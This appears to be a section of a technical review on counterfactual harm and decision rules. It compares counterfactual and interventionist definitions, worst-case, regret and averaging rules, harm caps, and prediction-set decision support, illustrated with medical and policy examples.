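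### Sequences of decisions

An AI system often makes many decisions in a row, such as adjusting a patient's treatment every few hours. Researchers commonly model this as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. Working out what would have happened under different actions requires a causal model of every step. Much of the earlier work assumed the Gumbel-max model, which gives each possible next state a random score and reuses the same random draws for the alternative action.

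Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, instead calculate the largest and smallest counterfactual probability that any compatible model gives. They treat each value of the background factors as a table listing the next state for every combination of state and action. A causal model assigns a probability to each table, and it is compatible if, for every transition, the probabilities of the tables containing that transition add up to its known probability. A process with 10 states and 4 actions has 10^40 such tables, too many to search directly, but they prove that simple formulas give the exact limits.

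Applied to a patient who died after treatment in the running example, their formulas without further assumptions put the chance of survival untreated anywhere from 0 to 100%, as in the first table. Over many steps, such wide limits quickly become useless. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions:

- Counterfactual stability: the outcome would have switched to another one only if the change of action raised that outcome's probability by a larger factor than it raised the observed outcome's.
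- Counterfactual monotonicity: observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and a possible outcome that didn't occur can't become more likely. (This differs from the assumption that a treatment never hurts anyone.)

Stability is a stronger assumption than it sounds, and the harm verdict it gives depends on how finely the modeller describes death. Withholding treatment multiplies the probability of death by 2.5, from 0.2 to 0.5, but that of recovery by only 0.625. Under stability, a patient who died after treatment would therefore have died without it, so the assumption makes both treatments harmless. If the states distinguish allergic deaths from deaths by disease, the same formulas still give a zero chance of harm for treatment 1 but a chance between 0 and 50% for treatment 2.

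Lally and colleagues argue that the assumptions aren't too restrictive, because they hardly narrow the limits in five test environments. In a simulated sepsis-treatment task, the average gap between the upper and lower limits was 0.138 with both assumptions and 0.140 with neither. In the least predictable navigation task, it was 0.55 with both and 0.65 with neither. However, these averages leave out transitions with an upper limit of zero, which include every case where stability rules out an outcome, such as the patient above.

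They then compute the policy with the best worst-case reward across the remaining models. In the sepsis task, its worst-case value averaged 1,660, compared with −85 for a policy based on the Gumbel-max model. It also did better in the other four environments. A policy designed for the worst case should do better on this measure, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on the choice of causal model.

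All this assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, allow for errors in estimating them. In one navigation task, they used recorded runs of a poor policy to estimate the reward that a better policy would have earned. The true average was 333:

| Data used to estimate the process | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
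|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 |
| Process known exactly | 249 | 387 |

More data reduces the gap from 215 to 148. Even with perfect knowledge of the process, a gap of 138 remains, entirely because the causal model is unknown.

Some verdicts hold despite this gap. Lally and colleagues look for the fewest action changes that would have raised the expected reward above a chosen threshold in every remaining model. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire in most counterfactual paths, and more than 60% of paths could reach the goal with two changes. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were necessary. An auditor could use this method to find which of an agent's decisions mattered to a failure, as long as stability and counterfactual monotonicity are reasonable assumptions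 for the system.

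## Does avoiding harm require counterfactuals at all?

Some statisticians respond to this uncertainty by dropping counterfactual harm from decisions. They judge a treatment by its average results, which experiments can measure, and ignore what would have happened to each patient otherwise. Defenders of counterfactuals reply that a treatment with good average results can still cause deaths that a careful doctor would want to prevent.

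### Interventionist harm

Sarvet and Stensrud call the alternative interventionist harm. A treatment does interventionist harm if patients with the same relevant features have lower expected utility with it than without it. The relevant features are the most detailed description of a patient for which doctors know whether the treatment helps or hurts on average.

In the running example, both treatments raise the recovery rate from 50% to 80%, so neither does interventionist harm. This holds in every model that fits the trials, including the one in which a fifth of all patients die from treatment 2 but would have recovered untreated.

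Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medical ethics is closer to this approach than to the counterfactual definition. When outcomes are uncertain, ethicists judge doctors by a standard of due care. If trials show that a new drug is no worse on average than an old one, doctors may prescribe either, even though some patients would have done better on the other drug. So if due care satisfies the duty to do no harm, that duty can't be a duty to avoid counterfactual harm.

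A standard of care based on recovery rates describes well how people judge doctors who can't know which patients a drug will hurt. It is less convincing when doctors understand the mechanism. Richens and colleagues expect doctors to prefer treatment 1 because they know that treatment 2 kills people, but the standard gives no reason for that preference.

### Which quantities experiments determine

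Some simple algebra shows where the two approaches separate. Let Y be 1 for recovery and 0 for death, with no treatment as the default. For a single patient,

benefit = Y_a(1 − Y_0) = Y_a − Y_aY_0

harm = Y_0(1 − Y_a) = Y_0 − Y_aY_0

benefit − harm = Y_a − Y_0

The product Y_aY_0, which trials can't measure, equals 1 only for a patient who would recover either way. It cancels when harm is subtracted from benefit, leaving Y_a − Y_0. These two terms can be averaged separately, so the average is the difference between the two recovery rates, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

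The formula for harm alone still contains the product. The average harm is 0.5 minus the share of patients who would recover either way. The trials only narrow that share to between 0.3 and 0.5, so the average harm is again somewhere between 0 and 0.2. The harm-penalised utility V contains the same product unless λ is 0.

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, generalise this to any number of options and outcomes. They consider losses (negative utilities) that depend on the decision d and on the outcomes of all the options. A loss is additive if it has the form

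loss = w_0(d, Y_0) + w_1(d, Y_1) + … + c(Y_0, Y_1, …)

Each w depends on the decision and on one potential outcome. The last term, c, may combine the outcomes in any way, but it is the same for every decision and so drops out when comparing them. (All the terms may also depend on covariates.)

Koch and Imai prove that the difference in expected loss between any two policies is identifiable if and only if the loss is additive. The theorem has three conditions:

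- The observed outcome is the potential outcome of the decision actually made.
- Among people with the same covariates, the decision is unrelated to their potential outcomes, and every option has some chance of being chosen.
- The loss has a finite limit.

A randomised trial meets the second condition by design. The "only if" part means that, for any other loss, the data leave some comparison open in at least some populations. Exceptions include a population in which nobody dies under one of the treatments. Assumptions can also help, for example that a treatment never hurts anyone, since then Y_aY_0 = Y_0 and the product disappears.

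With two options, every additive loss ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss that depends only on the decision and its actual outcome. For example, a loss might include regret about the outcome of the option not chosen. That regret equals the total for both outcomes minus the term for the chosen one, and the total is the same for either decision. So with two options, a counterfactual objective either ranks policies in the same way as an ordinary one or depends on something that experiments can't determine.

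With three or more options, additive losses can do more. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release, supervise or detain someone before trial, where detention prevents all crime. Suppose that a crime costs 10, supervision costs 1, detention costs 2, and detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released costs a further 2. Suppose also that 80% of people commit no crime under supervision in both of two districts:

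| District | No crime if released | Loss: release | Loss: supervise | Loss: detain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 4 | 3 | 3.2 |
| B | 30% | 7 | 3 | 2.6 |

The judge should supervise people in district A and detain them in district B. An ordinary loss couldn't rank supervision above detention in one district and below it in the other, because each has the same results in both districts. Yet the table uses only rates that experiments can measure. In contrast, a penalty for releasing someone who then commits a crime that supervision would have prevented isn't identifiable, because it depends on the product of two potential outcomes.

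In medicine, an additive loss can similarly penalise treating patients who would have recovered anyway, but it can't add a special penalty for killing them. It also can't distinguish treatments 1 and 2 unless it favours one drug by name, because they have the same recovery rate.

### Mueller and Pearl's example

Koch and Imai's conditions exclude data from patients who choose treatments for unrecorded reasons. Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that doctors deciding how to treat individuals should combine such data with trial data, as Tian and Pearl did in the invented lawsuit.

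Their main example is an invented drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. But the two groups differ when people choose for themselves:

| Result of free choice | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and survived | 19% | 49% |
| Took the drug and died | 51% | 21% |
| Went without and survived | 21% | 21% |
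| Went without and died | 9% | 9% |

According to the trial, 21% of women would survive if nobody took the drug, and all of them are among the women who went without it. The trial also shows that 51% would die if everyone took the drug, and all of them are among the women who chose it. So no woman would both survive without the drug and die with it, which means that the drug harms no women.

If all men took the drug, 49% would survive, and all of those survivors would be men who chose it. Every man who avoids the drug would therefore die if he took it. Since 21% of all men avoid it and survive, the drug harms 21% of men. By similar reasoning, it saves 49%. The trial alone would show only that the drug harms between 0 and 21% of either sex.

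Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose a doctor gives the drug only if the probability of benefit is at least three times the probability of harm, which corresponds to λ=2 in Richens and colleagues' formula. For men, these probabilities are 49% and 21%. Because 49 is less than 3 × 21, the doctor withholds the drug, and 21% of men survive instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

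In general, no rule that uses the same information can save more people than the rule that maximises survival, so more people die whenever a counterfactual rule recommends something else. Sarvet and Stensrud add that nobody could check afterwards whether a counterfactual rule had worked, because its success depends partly on outcomes that never occurred.

How much these extra deaths count against the counterfactual approach depends on λ and on the options. An agent with a high λ deliberately accepts a lower survival rate to avoid causing deaths, and many people would reject that trade-off. But choosing treatment 1 over treatment 2 leads to no more deaths on average, since both have the same recovery rate. An agent that used harm only to break such ties would avoid Dawid and Senn's ethical objection, but it would still need to know which treatment does more harm.

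The two approaches may also disagree less often than the example suggests. Dawid and Senn give another dataset in which the benefit is between 28% and 40% and the harm between 0 and 12%, and they warn that weighing benefit against harm could again lead doctors to withhold the drug. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) points out that the same threefold rule supports treatment here, because even in the worst case the benefit is 40% and the harm 12%, a ratio of more than three to one.

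### Do the two analyses agree?

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that Mueller and Pearl's comparison is unfair. The counterfactual analysis uses data on what patients choose, while the interventionist analysis uses only the trial. Combining the two datasets also reveals the average effect of the drug among patients who would choose it and among those who would avoid it:

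| Men who, left to themselves, would | Share of men | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Avoid the drug | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The drug does interventionist harm to the men who would avoid it, the same men it harms under the counterfactual analysis. Both analyses also support having doctors ask men what they would choose and follow their answers. Under this policy, 70% of men survive, compared with 49% if every man gets the drug.

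Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement holds whenever the two datasets describe the same population. The data prove that a treatment counterfactually harms someone if and only if they prove that it lowers average survival among those who would choose it or among those who would avoid it.

This is a strong reply to the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect harm, but the theorem covers only harm that the data prove. In the running example, neither analysis detects any harm from treatment 2, although the treatment may kill up to 20% of patients who would have recovered untreated. The two sides can still disagree about what to do. If a doctor can't find out what a male patient would have chosen, Dawid and Senn would give him the drug, while the threefold rule would require withholding it.

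The example also depends on very unusual patients, because every man who avoids the drug would die if he took it and every man who chooses it would die without it. An exact figure for harm requires some certainty of this kind, as it did with Kallus's covariates.

Dawid and Senn also doubt that trial patients are ever similar enough to other patients for their data to be combined. In the TARGET study of osteoarthritis, some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, using almost identical protocols. Patients in the two parts still differed at the start, and outcomes differed between the parts even among patients who took lumiracoxib. Patients in a trial would probably differ more from those in ordinary medical records.

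### The tuberculosis cycle

Sawant and Stensrud argue that counterfactual harm causes trouble even when everything about the patients is known. Their tuberculosis example, which came up earlier as an objection to moving defaults, has six outcomes with utilities from 1 to 6. The numbers are invented:

| Treatment | Outcomes (utility in brackets) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep a latent infection (4) | 3.5 |
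| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant disease (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant disease (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

The expected utilities are equal, so no treatment does interventionist harm compared with another. Counting how many patients do better on each treatment gives a different picture:

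- Between 1/2 and 2/3 do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment.
- Between 1/2 and 2/3 do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones.
- Between 2/3 and 5/6 do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics.

The three comparisons form the cycle described earlier. This cycle doesn't depend on which causal model is true, because the ranges cover every model that fits the trials, though in the most extreme models the first two comparisons are ties. If healthier patients tend to do better on every treatment, the share can be exactly 2/3 in all three comparisons.

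Because Richens and colleagues' rule measures the size of losses, it avoids the cycle even if the default changes after every switch. A harm-averse agent switches only if expected benefit exceeds expected harm, so every switch raises expected utility and no series of switches can lead back to the start. In the tuberculosis example, no switch raises expected utility, so the agent keeps whichever treatment it started with.

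A fixed default also prevents the cycle, even if a doctor only counts patients. The doctor compares every treatment with the same default and picks the one with the largest surplus of patients helped over patients harmed. But the choice then depends on the default:

| Default | Best by counting patients | Best by V, for any λ above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Strong antibiotics | No treatment |
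| Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | Strong antibiotics |
| Weak antibiotics | No treatment | Weak antibiotics |

(The first two results in the middle column can be ties.)

Some uncertainty about the causal model also remains. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is between 2/3 and 1 for strong antibiotics and between 2/3 and 5/6 for weak antibiotics. Giving no treatment is best in every compatible model, but which antibiotic comes second depends on the model.

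Interventionist rankings can never be circular, because they order treatments by a single number. But that number depends on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud give two other scales that keep the six outcomes in the same order:

| Utilities, from death to full cure | None | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

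The second scale reverses the ranking. On the first scale, in every compatible model, a harm-averse agent whose default is no treatment agrees with the interventionist when λ is below about 1.8 and prefers no treatment when λ is above about 2.8.

### Chance and fixed traits

Dawid and Senn also object on philosophical grounds, arguing that it makes sense to speak of what would have happened to a patient only if the patient's condition and the laws of physics already determine the answer. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) show why this could matter in practice.

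Suppose someone has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun but may switch to a seven-chamber gun, with one bullet in each. Switching is better because it lowers the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7. But suppose a rule gives a death caused by switching a weight of 1 and a life saved by switching a weight of 0.5. If the two guns are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that only the six-chamber gun would kill the player and a 5/42 chance that only the seven-chamber gun would. Switching then scores 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the rule recommends keeping the more dangerous gun.

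Gelman and Mikhaeil solve the problem by treating each potential outcome as random. The player has a probability of survival with each gun instead of a fixed fate, and the rule compares these probabilities. Switching raises everyone's probability of survival from 5/6 to 6/7, so its score is 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84 and the rule recommends it.

Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with two antidotes to a deadly snakebite. The current one fails for the one-sixth of people with a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails for the one-seventh with an unrelated condition. The numbers are the same as in the first case, but switching would kill particular people whom the current antidote would have saved. They accept that a doctor might reasonably give those deaths extra weight.

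On this view, the harm done by treatment 2 depends on how much of each patient's outcome is chance. If allergic reactions strike at random, robust patients go from certain recovery to an 80% chance of recovery. The average harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the same as when the allergy is a fixed trait. But if recovery without treatment is also pure chance, every patient goes from a 50% chance to an 80% chance, and the harm is zero. The trials would give the same results in all three cases.

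*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) offers a compromise between Pearl and Dawid by generalising Pearl's models so that they no longer require a deterministic world. This answers the philosophical objection, but someone applying such a model to a patient still has to decide what is chance and what is a fixed trait.

### Are counterfactual preferences consistent?

Gelman and Mikhaeil also say that rules like the one in the roulette example violate the axioms of classical decision theory. Koch and colleagues reply that this depends on what the agent's preferences are about. They keep the four standard axioms:

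- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does after mixing each with the same third prospect in the same proportion.
- Continuity: a small enough change in probabilities doesn't reverse a strict preference.

Classical theory usually applies these axioms to probabilities of actual outcomes. Koch and colleagues apply them to probabilities of the decision together with all its potential outcomes. They prove that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they maximise the expected value of some counterfactual utility. What they drop is the assumption that outcomes that didn't occur are irrelevant. Restoring it, in full or in part, gives narrower classes of utility:

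| Additional axiom | Resulting utilities | Can experiments rank policies? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any counterfactual utility | Generally not |
| How the potential outcomes go together is irrelevant | Additive utilities | Yes |
| Outcomes that didn't occur are irrelevant | Ordinary utilities | Yes |

One defense of the theory treats the tuberculosis example as three separate decisions, each between different potential outcomes, so the three preferences don't contradict one another. But a doctor who made the three choices one after another would still end up back at no treatment.

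They also defend the rule in the roulette example by moving the example to a court. Suppose 83% of people whom a judge releases before trial are not rearrested, compared with 86% of those who have to pay cash bail. If each person's outcomes under release and under bail are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge who cares more about the harm done by the state than about the crimes it prevents could reasonably choose release, although the numbers are the same as for the two guns.

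Koch and colleagues argue that Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution is ambiguous, because two formulas can agree whenever outcomes are either 0 or 1 but disagree once probabilities replace those outcomes. For the two guns, one formula gives 0.5 in favour of switching and another gives −1/21. They also prove that, with two options and under mild conditions, a rule based on such probabilities always recommends the same option as some rule without counterfactuals. This is hardly a problem for roulette, since Gelman and Mikhaeil want that result there. In medicine, where patients differ in unrecorded ways, the extra weight on harm can still matter, but its effect again depends on how each patient's chances with treatment relate to their chances without it.

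The two sides' main disagreement is over the assumption that Koch and colleagues drop. For example, two hospitals could both give every patient treatment 2 and see 80% recover. At the first, every patient who dies would also have died untreated. At the second, every patient who dies would have recovered untreated. A harm-averse agent prefers the first hospital at any positive λ. Dawid and Senn would consider the two equally good, and no trial at either hospital would reveal the difference. Koch and colleagues' proof shows that the agent's preference is consistent, but it gives no reason to share that preference and no way to find out which hospital is which.

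## How should an agent choose when harm can only be bounded?

Under the axioms that Koch and colleagues adopt, an agent can rank its options once it knows the joint distribution of patients' potential outcomes. But trial results give only a range of possible harm for each option, so the agent needs a further rule for choosing between options based on those ranges.

### Four decision rules

Each of these rules considers every model that fits the experiments:

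- Upper-bound rule: calculate the harm-penalised utility V using the greatest harm that any of the models allows, and choose the option with the highest result.
- Worst-case rule: find each option's lowest V in any of the models, and choose the option for which this is highest.
- Regret rule: an option's regret in a model is how far its V falls short of the best option's V in that model. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.
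- Prior-averaging rule: give each model a probability, and choose the option with the highest average V.

Suppose only one of the two treatments is in stock and the agent's harm aversion is λ=2. Treating is worth 0.8 − 2h, where the harm h is anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Not treating is the default, so it is worth 0.5 in every model.

| Rule | Treat | Don't treat | Choice | Withholds treatment if λ is above |
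|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 0.4 | 0.5 | Don't treat | 1.5 |
| Worst case | 0.4 | 0.5 | Don't treat | 1.5 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0.1 | 0.3 | Treat | 3 |
| Average, all values of h equally likely | 0.6 | 0.5 | Treat | 3 |

The upper-bound and worst-case rules always agree, because trials determine each option's expected utility and leave only its harm uncertain. The regret rule differs because it also counts what the agent gives up by not treating. Withholding the treatment has a regret of 0.3 if the treatment harms nobody, while giving it has a regret of only 0.1 if it does as much harm as possible.

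With averaging, the agent treats if its prior puts the average value of h below 0.15. Trials can't correct this prior, so two doctors whose averages fall on either side of 0.15 would still disagree after any number of trials.

### What the worst case is compared with

A less obvious problem with the worst-case rule follows from a result in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022). In any given model, the choice depends only on the difference in value between treating and not treating, which is 0.3 − 2h in the example. There are two natural ways to get this difference. The agent can subtract 2 points for every patient whom treatment harms, or add 2 points for every patient whom withholding treatment saves from that harm.

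| Scoring | Treat | Don't treat | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for causing harm | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.5 | Don't treat |
| Credit for avoiding harm | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Treat |

A doctor who knew h would make the same choice under either scoring, but the worst-case rule recommends a different option under each. The regret and averaging rules recommend the same option under both because they depend only on differences between options.

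Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the first scoring amounts to limiting the worst loss compared with never treating anyone, and the second to limiting the worst loss compared with always treating. When 50% of patients recover untreated and λ=2, their formulas favor treatment under the first scoring only if at least 83% of patients recover with it. Under the second, 50% is enough, as if harm didn't matter. Under the regret rule, the threshold is 75%.

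### Replacing harm with its upper limit

A short proof shows why the upper-bound rule, which Richens and colleagues suggest in an appendix, guarantees the intended ratio of benefit to harm. Write H for the upper limit on the harm of action a, and suppose the agent chooses a over the default action d. The default has no harm, so

E[U|a] − λH ≥ E[U|d]

The gain in expected utility over the default is therefore at least λH. The true harm can't exceed H, so the gain is also at least λE[h|a]. But the gain equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which gives

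E[b|a] − E[h|a] ≥ λE[h|a], and so E[b|a] ≥ (1+λ)E[h|a]

This holds whichever model is true. At λ=2, the benefit must be at least three times the harm. In the model where treatment harms 20% of patients, it benefits 50%, only 2.5 times as many, so an agent can keep the guarantee only by withholding treatment. The regret rule recommends treatment, so an agent that follows it loses the guarantee.

However, the guarantee covers only comparisons with the default. When both treatments are in stock, they have the same upper limit of 0.2, so the agent may pick either. If the original model of the two treatments is correct, choosing treatment 2 over treatment 1 means accepting 0.1 more harm for 0.1 more benefit. An agent with λ=2 should require 0.3 more benefit to accept that much more harm.

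The agent can even prefer the more harmful treatment. If treatment 2 cured 81% of patients instead of 80%, its upper limit would fall to 0.19 and it would score higher than treatment 1 at every λ. A higher recovery rate with treatment never raises the upper limit, so the rule ranks treatments by recovery rate alone. Harm aversion then affects whether the agent treats, but not which treatment it picks.

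Knowledge of the mechanism can break the tie. If pharmacologists know that treatment 1 does nothing to the patients it fails to cure, the upper limit on its harm falls to 0, and the agent prefers it at any positive λ.

### The limit for a single death

The same appendix gives a limit for a patient who has already died after treatment. Let Y_1 be the outcome with the treatment, and suppose that a trial assigned it at random. The chance that the patient would have lived untreated is

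P(Y_0=1 | A=1, Y=0) = P(Y_0=1, Y_1=0) / P(Y_1=0)

The numerator can't exceed P(Y_0=1) or P(Y_1=0), so the chance is at most

min{1, P(Y_0=1) / P(Y_1=0)}

In the running example, the fraction is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the limit is 1 and the trial rules nothing out. The limit is more useful when few patients recover untreated. If only 10% did, and 20% died after treatment, at most half of those deaths could count as harm.

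The appendix appears to print this fraction upside down, as P(Y_1=0)/P(Y_0=1), which would give a limit of 0.4. That can't be right, because if only robust patients are allergic, everyone who died after treatment 2 would have lived untreated. The mistake would also affect decisions. An agent that used it would put the expected harm at no more than 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. At λ=2 it would score the treatment at 0.64 and prescribe it, without the guarantee that the upper limit was supposed to provide. (The appendix's limit for the whole population is correct.)

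### Regret with two treatments

The regret rule also has a weakness when both treatments are in stock and the agent knows nothing about their mechanisms. Treatment 1 might do the maximum harm of 0.2 while treatment 2 does none, in which case the regret from choosing treatment 1 would be 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The reverse is also possible, so both treatments have a largest regret of 0.4. Giving no treatment still has a largest regret of 0.3.

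At λ=2, the agent therefore gives a treatment if it is the only one in stock, but gives neither if two equally good treatments are in stock. It can avoid this by flipping a coin for each patient to choose between them, which lowers the largest regret to 0.2. But a hospital might struggle to explain to patients why a coin flip is acceptable when choosing either treatment outright is not.

### A study of heart catheters

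Ben-Michael and colleagues study the case of one treatment and two possible outcomes, where this reversal can't occur. They apply the worst-case and regret rules to right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors insert a tube into the artery that leads to the lungs. Their data cover 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had the procedure. Doctors decided who had it, so the analysis assumes that the recorded characteristics explain any link between those decisions and survival.

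The procedure raised 30-day mortality by an estimated 4.5 percentage points on average, but it may still save some patients by leading to the right treatment. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for simple decision trees, based on ten clinical variables, for deciding who should have it. They varied the weight on a death caused by the procedure from half to twice the weight on a life saved (λ from −0.5 to 1).

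| Policy | Most patients it could harm | Most patients it could fail to help |
|---|---|---|
| Use the procedure for almost nobody | Almost none | 25% |
| Weigh harm and benefit equally (λ=0) | 6% | Over 18% |
| Use the procedure for almost everybody | 30% | Almost none |

As λ rose above 0, both rules recommended the procedure for fewer patients, though the decline was less sharp under the regret rule. Estimated mortality was lowest at λ=0 and higher for the policy that rarely used the procedure. This is expected, since only the λ=0 policy aims purely at survival, but it shows that cautiously limiting a procedure can raise mortality even when the procedure does more harm than good on average.

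More data would not settle which policy is best. In a simulation with up to 10,000 patients, the regret of the chosen policy fell at first and then levelled off above zero if harm and benefit had different weights.

### Capping the share of patients harmed

Many people would find it easier to set a cap on harm than to choose λ. A hospital could require that treatment harm at most 10% of all patients in every model that fits the trials. In the running example, treating everyone could harm 20%, so the hospital could meet the cap by treating a random half of its patients. The recovery rate would fall from 80% to 65%.

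A cap on harm prevents fewer recoveries when doctors can tell which patients to treat. Kallus extends the bounds on harm to policies that treat only some patients. In the earlier example, the hospital could use the blood test to treat only the half of patients who test negative, since the others do better untreated. Then 90% of all patients recover and the treatment harms at most 5%, well within the cap.

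In practice, the hospital would have to estimate these limits from a finite trial. Kallus's estimator is designed to err on the safe side. For each kind of patient, the upper limit on harm is the smaller of two rates, and if the estimator picks the wrong one, the result is too high rather than too low. (This assumes a large sample and an accurate model of either the outcomes or who received treatment.)

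*Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a method for learning policies. The method estimates a policy's reward and an upper limit on the share of people it harms, then searches for the policy with the highest reward that meets a no-harm criterion. According to *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026), the method assumes that the potential outcomes are not negatively correlated. In the running example, that assumption would lower the limit on harm from 20% to 10%, so a 10% cap would allow the hospital to treat everyone. But if the allergy affected only robust patients, treating everyone would harm 20% of them all, twice the cap. In Jin and Egami's simulations, the method far exceeded its cap when the assumption was false.

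Their own method doesn't need the assumption. It uses data from a randomised trial and works as follows:

1. Flag everyone whom the treatment might harm, meaning patients who died with it and patients who recovered without it. This includes every patient whom it does harm, along with many others.
2. For each kind of patient, keep only the data from the trial arm in which flags are predicted to be rarer.
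3. Rank patients by their predicted gain from treatment divided by the predicted upper limit on harm.
4. Treat a new patient only if flagged patients who rank at least as high make up no more than the capped share of the data kept in step 2. (The new patient counts as flagged.)

Jin and Egami prove that the cap holds for a trial of any size, even if the predictions are poor. Poor predictions only make the policy less beneficial. With accurate predictions and enough data, the policy does as well as any other policy that respects the cap in every compatible model. But the guarantee covers only the average over all patients, so the harm could fall mostly on one group unless the designers apply the method to each group separately.

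They tested the method on an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. A control group had a neutral conversation with the model. The outcome was good if a participant's belief score was below 50 afterwards, so the harmed participants are those who would have dropped below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. With a cap of 2.5%, the results for 667 test participants were:

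| Policy | Participants treated | Estimated upper limit on harm | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Jin and Egami's method | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The cap reduced good outcomes by about two percentage points, which is no more than the standard error of the estimates. The reduction was small partly because few participants could be harmed, as only 10% would have had a good outcome without the treatment.

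*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* extends these methods to improving an existing policy under a cap on worst-case harm. Under certain conditions, the best approach is to rank groups by a priority score and move each chosen group directly to the treatment that is best for it on average. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends them to sequences of decisions. It estimates the harm in each recorded case, subtracts a penalty from the outcome and trains a policy on the adjusted data. The paper proves a limit on how far this policy falls short of the best one, but the limit includes the error in estimating harm, and experiments alone can't show how large that error is.

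### Systems that advise human experts

An AI system can also cause harm by giving advice. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study systems that narrow the possible answers, such as diagnoses, to a list from which a human expert must choose. The list can prevent mistakes, but it may leave out the correct answer. The system causes harm when an expert who would have been right without the list is wrong with it.

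Straitouri and colleagues show how to estimate this harm before anyone uses the system, from answers that experts gave on their own. They rely on one of two assumptions:

- Counterfactual monotonicity: an expert who would pick the correct answer from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it.
- Interventional monotonicity: for cases with the same features and correct answer, experts are right at least as often with the shorter list, provided that it contains the correct answer.

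Under the counterfactual assumption, the system does harm exactly when the expert would have been right alone and the list leaves out the correct answer. Anyone with the experts' answers and the system's lists can count these cases. But no experiment can verify the assumption, because it compares what the same expert would do with two different lists in the same case.

Experiments can test the interventional assumption, but it gives only a range for the harm. Suppose experts working alone are right in 80% of cases. The list leaves out the correct answer in 6% of cases, half of which the experts would have got right alone, so the harm is at least 3%. In the other 94% of cases, the list contains the correct answer, and experts working alone would get 17 of those 94 percentage points wrong. Under the assumption, they can't be wrong more often with the list in these cases, so these cases add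 at most 17 percentage points to the harm, for an upper limit of 20%.

That upper limit is very loose. A list of every possible answer changes nothing, so it can't do harm, but the formula still gives it a limit of 20%, the experts' own error rate. A hospital that accepted only the testable assumption and capped harm at 10% would have to reject even this list.

Under one of the assumptions, Straitouri and colleagues use a calibration method to find list lengths that keep average harm below a chosen cap. In data from two studies of human experts' predictions, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so a cap on harm may rule out the system that makes experts most accurate.

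They argue that their definition is more practical than the one from Richens and colleagues because it starts from what experts do alone, and so doesn't require using the system first. On average, though, the two definitions give the same number, because both count the cases in which an expert would be right alone but wrong with the system. The practical advantage therefore comes from the monotonicity assumptions.

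### The cost of caution

Worst-case rules favour inaction when the default is to do nothing, because the default does no harm in any model, while the upper bound on a treatment's harm includes any harm the agent can't rule out. In the running example with λ=2, a worst-case agent withholds the treatment, so 50% of patients recover instead of 80%. If the treatment in fact harms nobody, 30 in every 100 patients die who would have recovered with it, and withholding it protects no one.

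If treatment is the default instead, the same rule favours treating. Withholding treatment could then harm up to half of all patients, those who would recover only if treated. The worst-case score for withholding is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, compared with 0.8 for treating. The rule penalises possible harm from departing from the default, whether or not the default is safer for patients.

The regret rule seems better when there are two options and no strong reason to favour the default. The worst-case rule makes more sense when an agent has promised someone, such as a regulator, a certain ratio of benefit to harm. Averaging avoids the problems of both, but only if doctors know enough about the mechanism to defend a prior.

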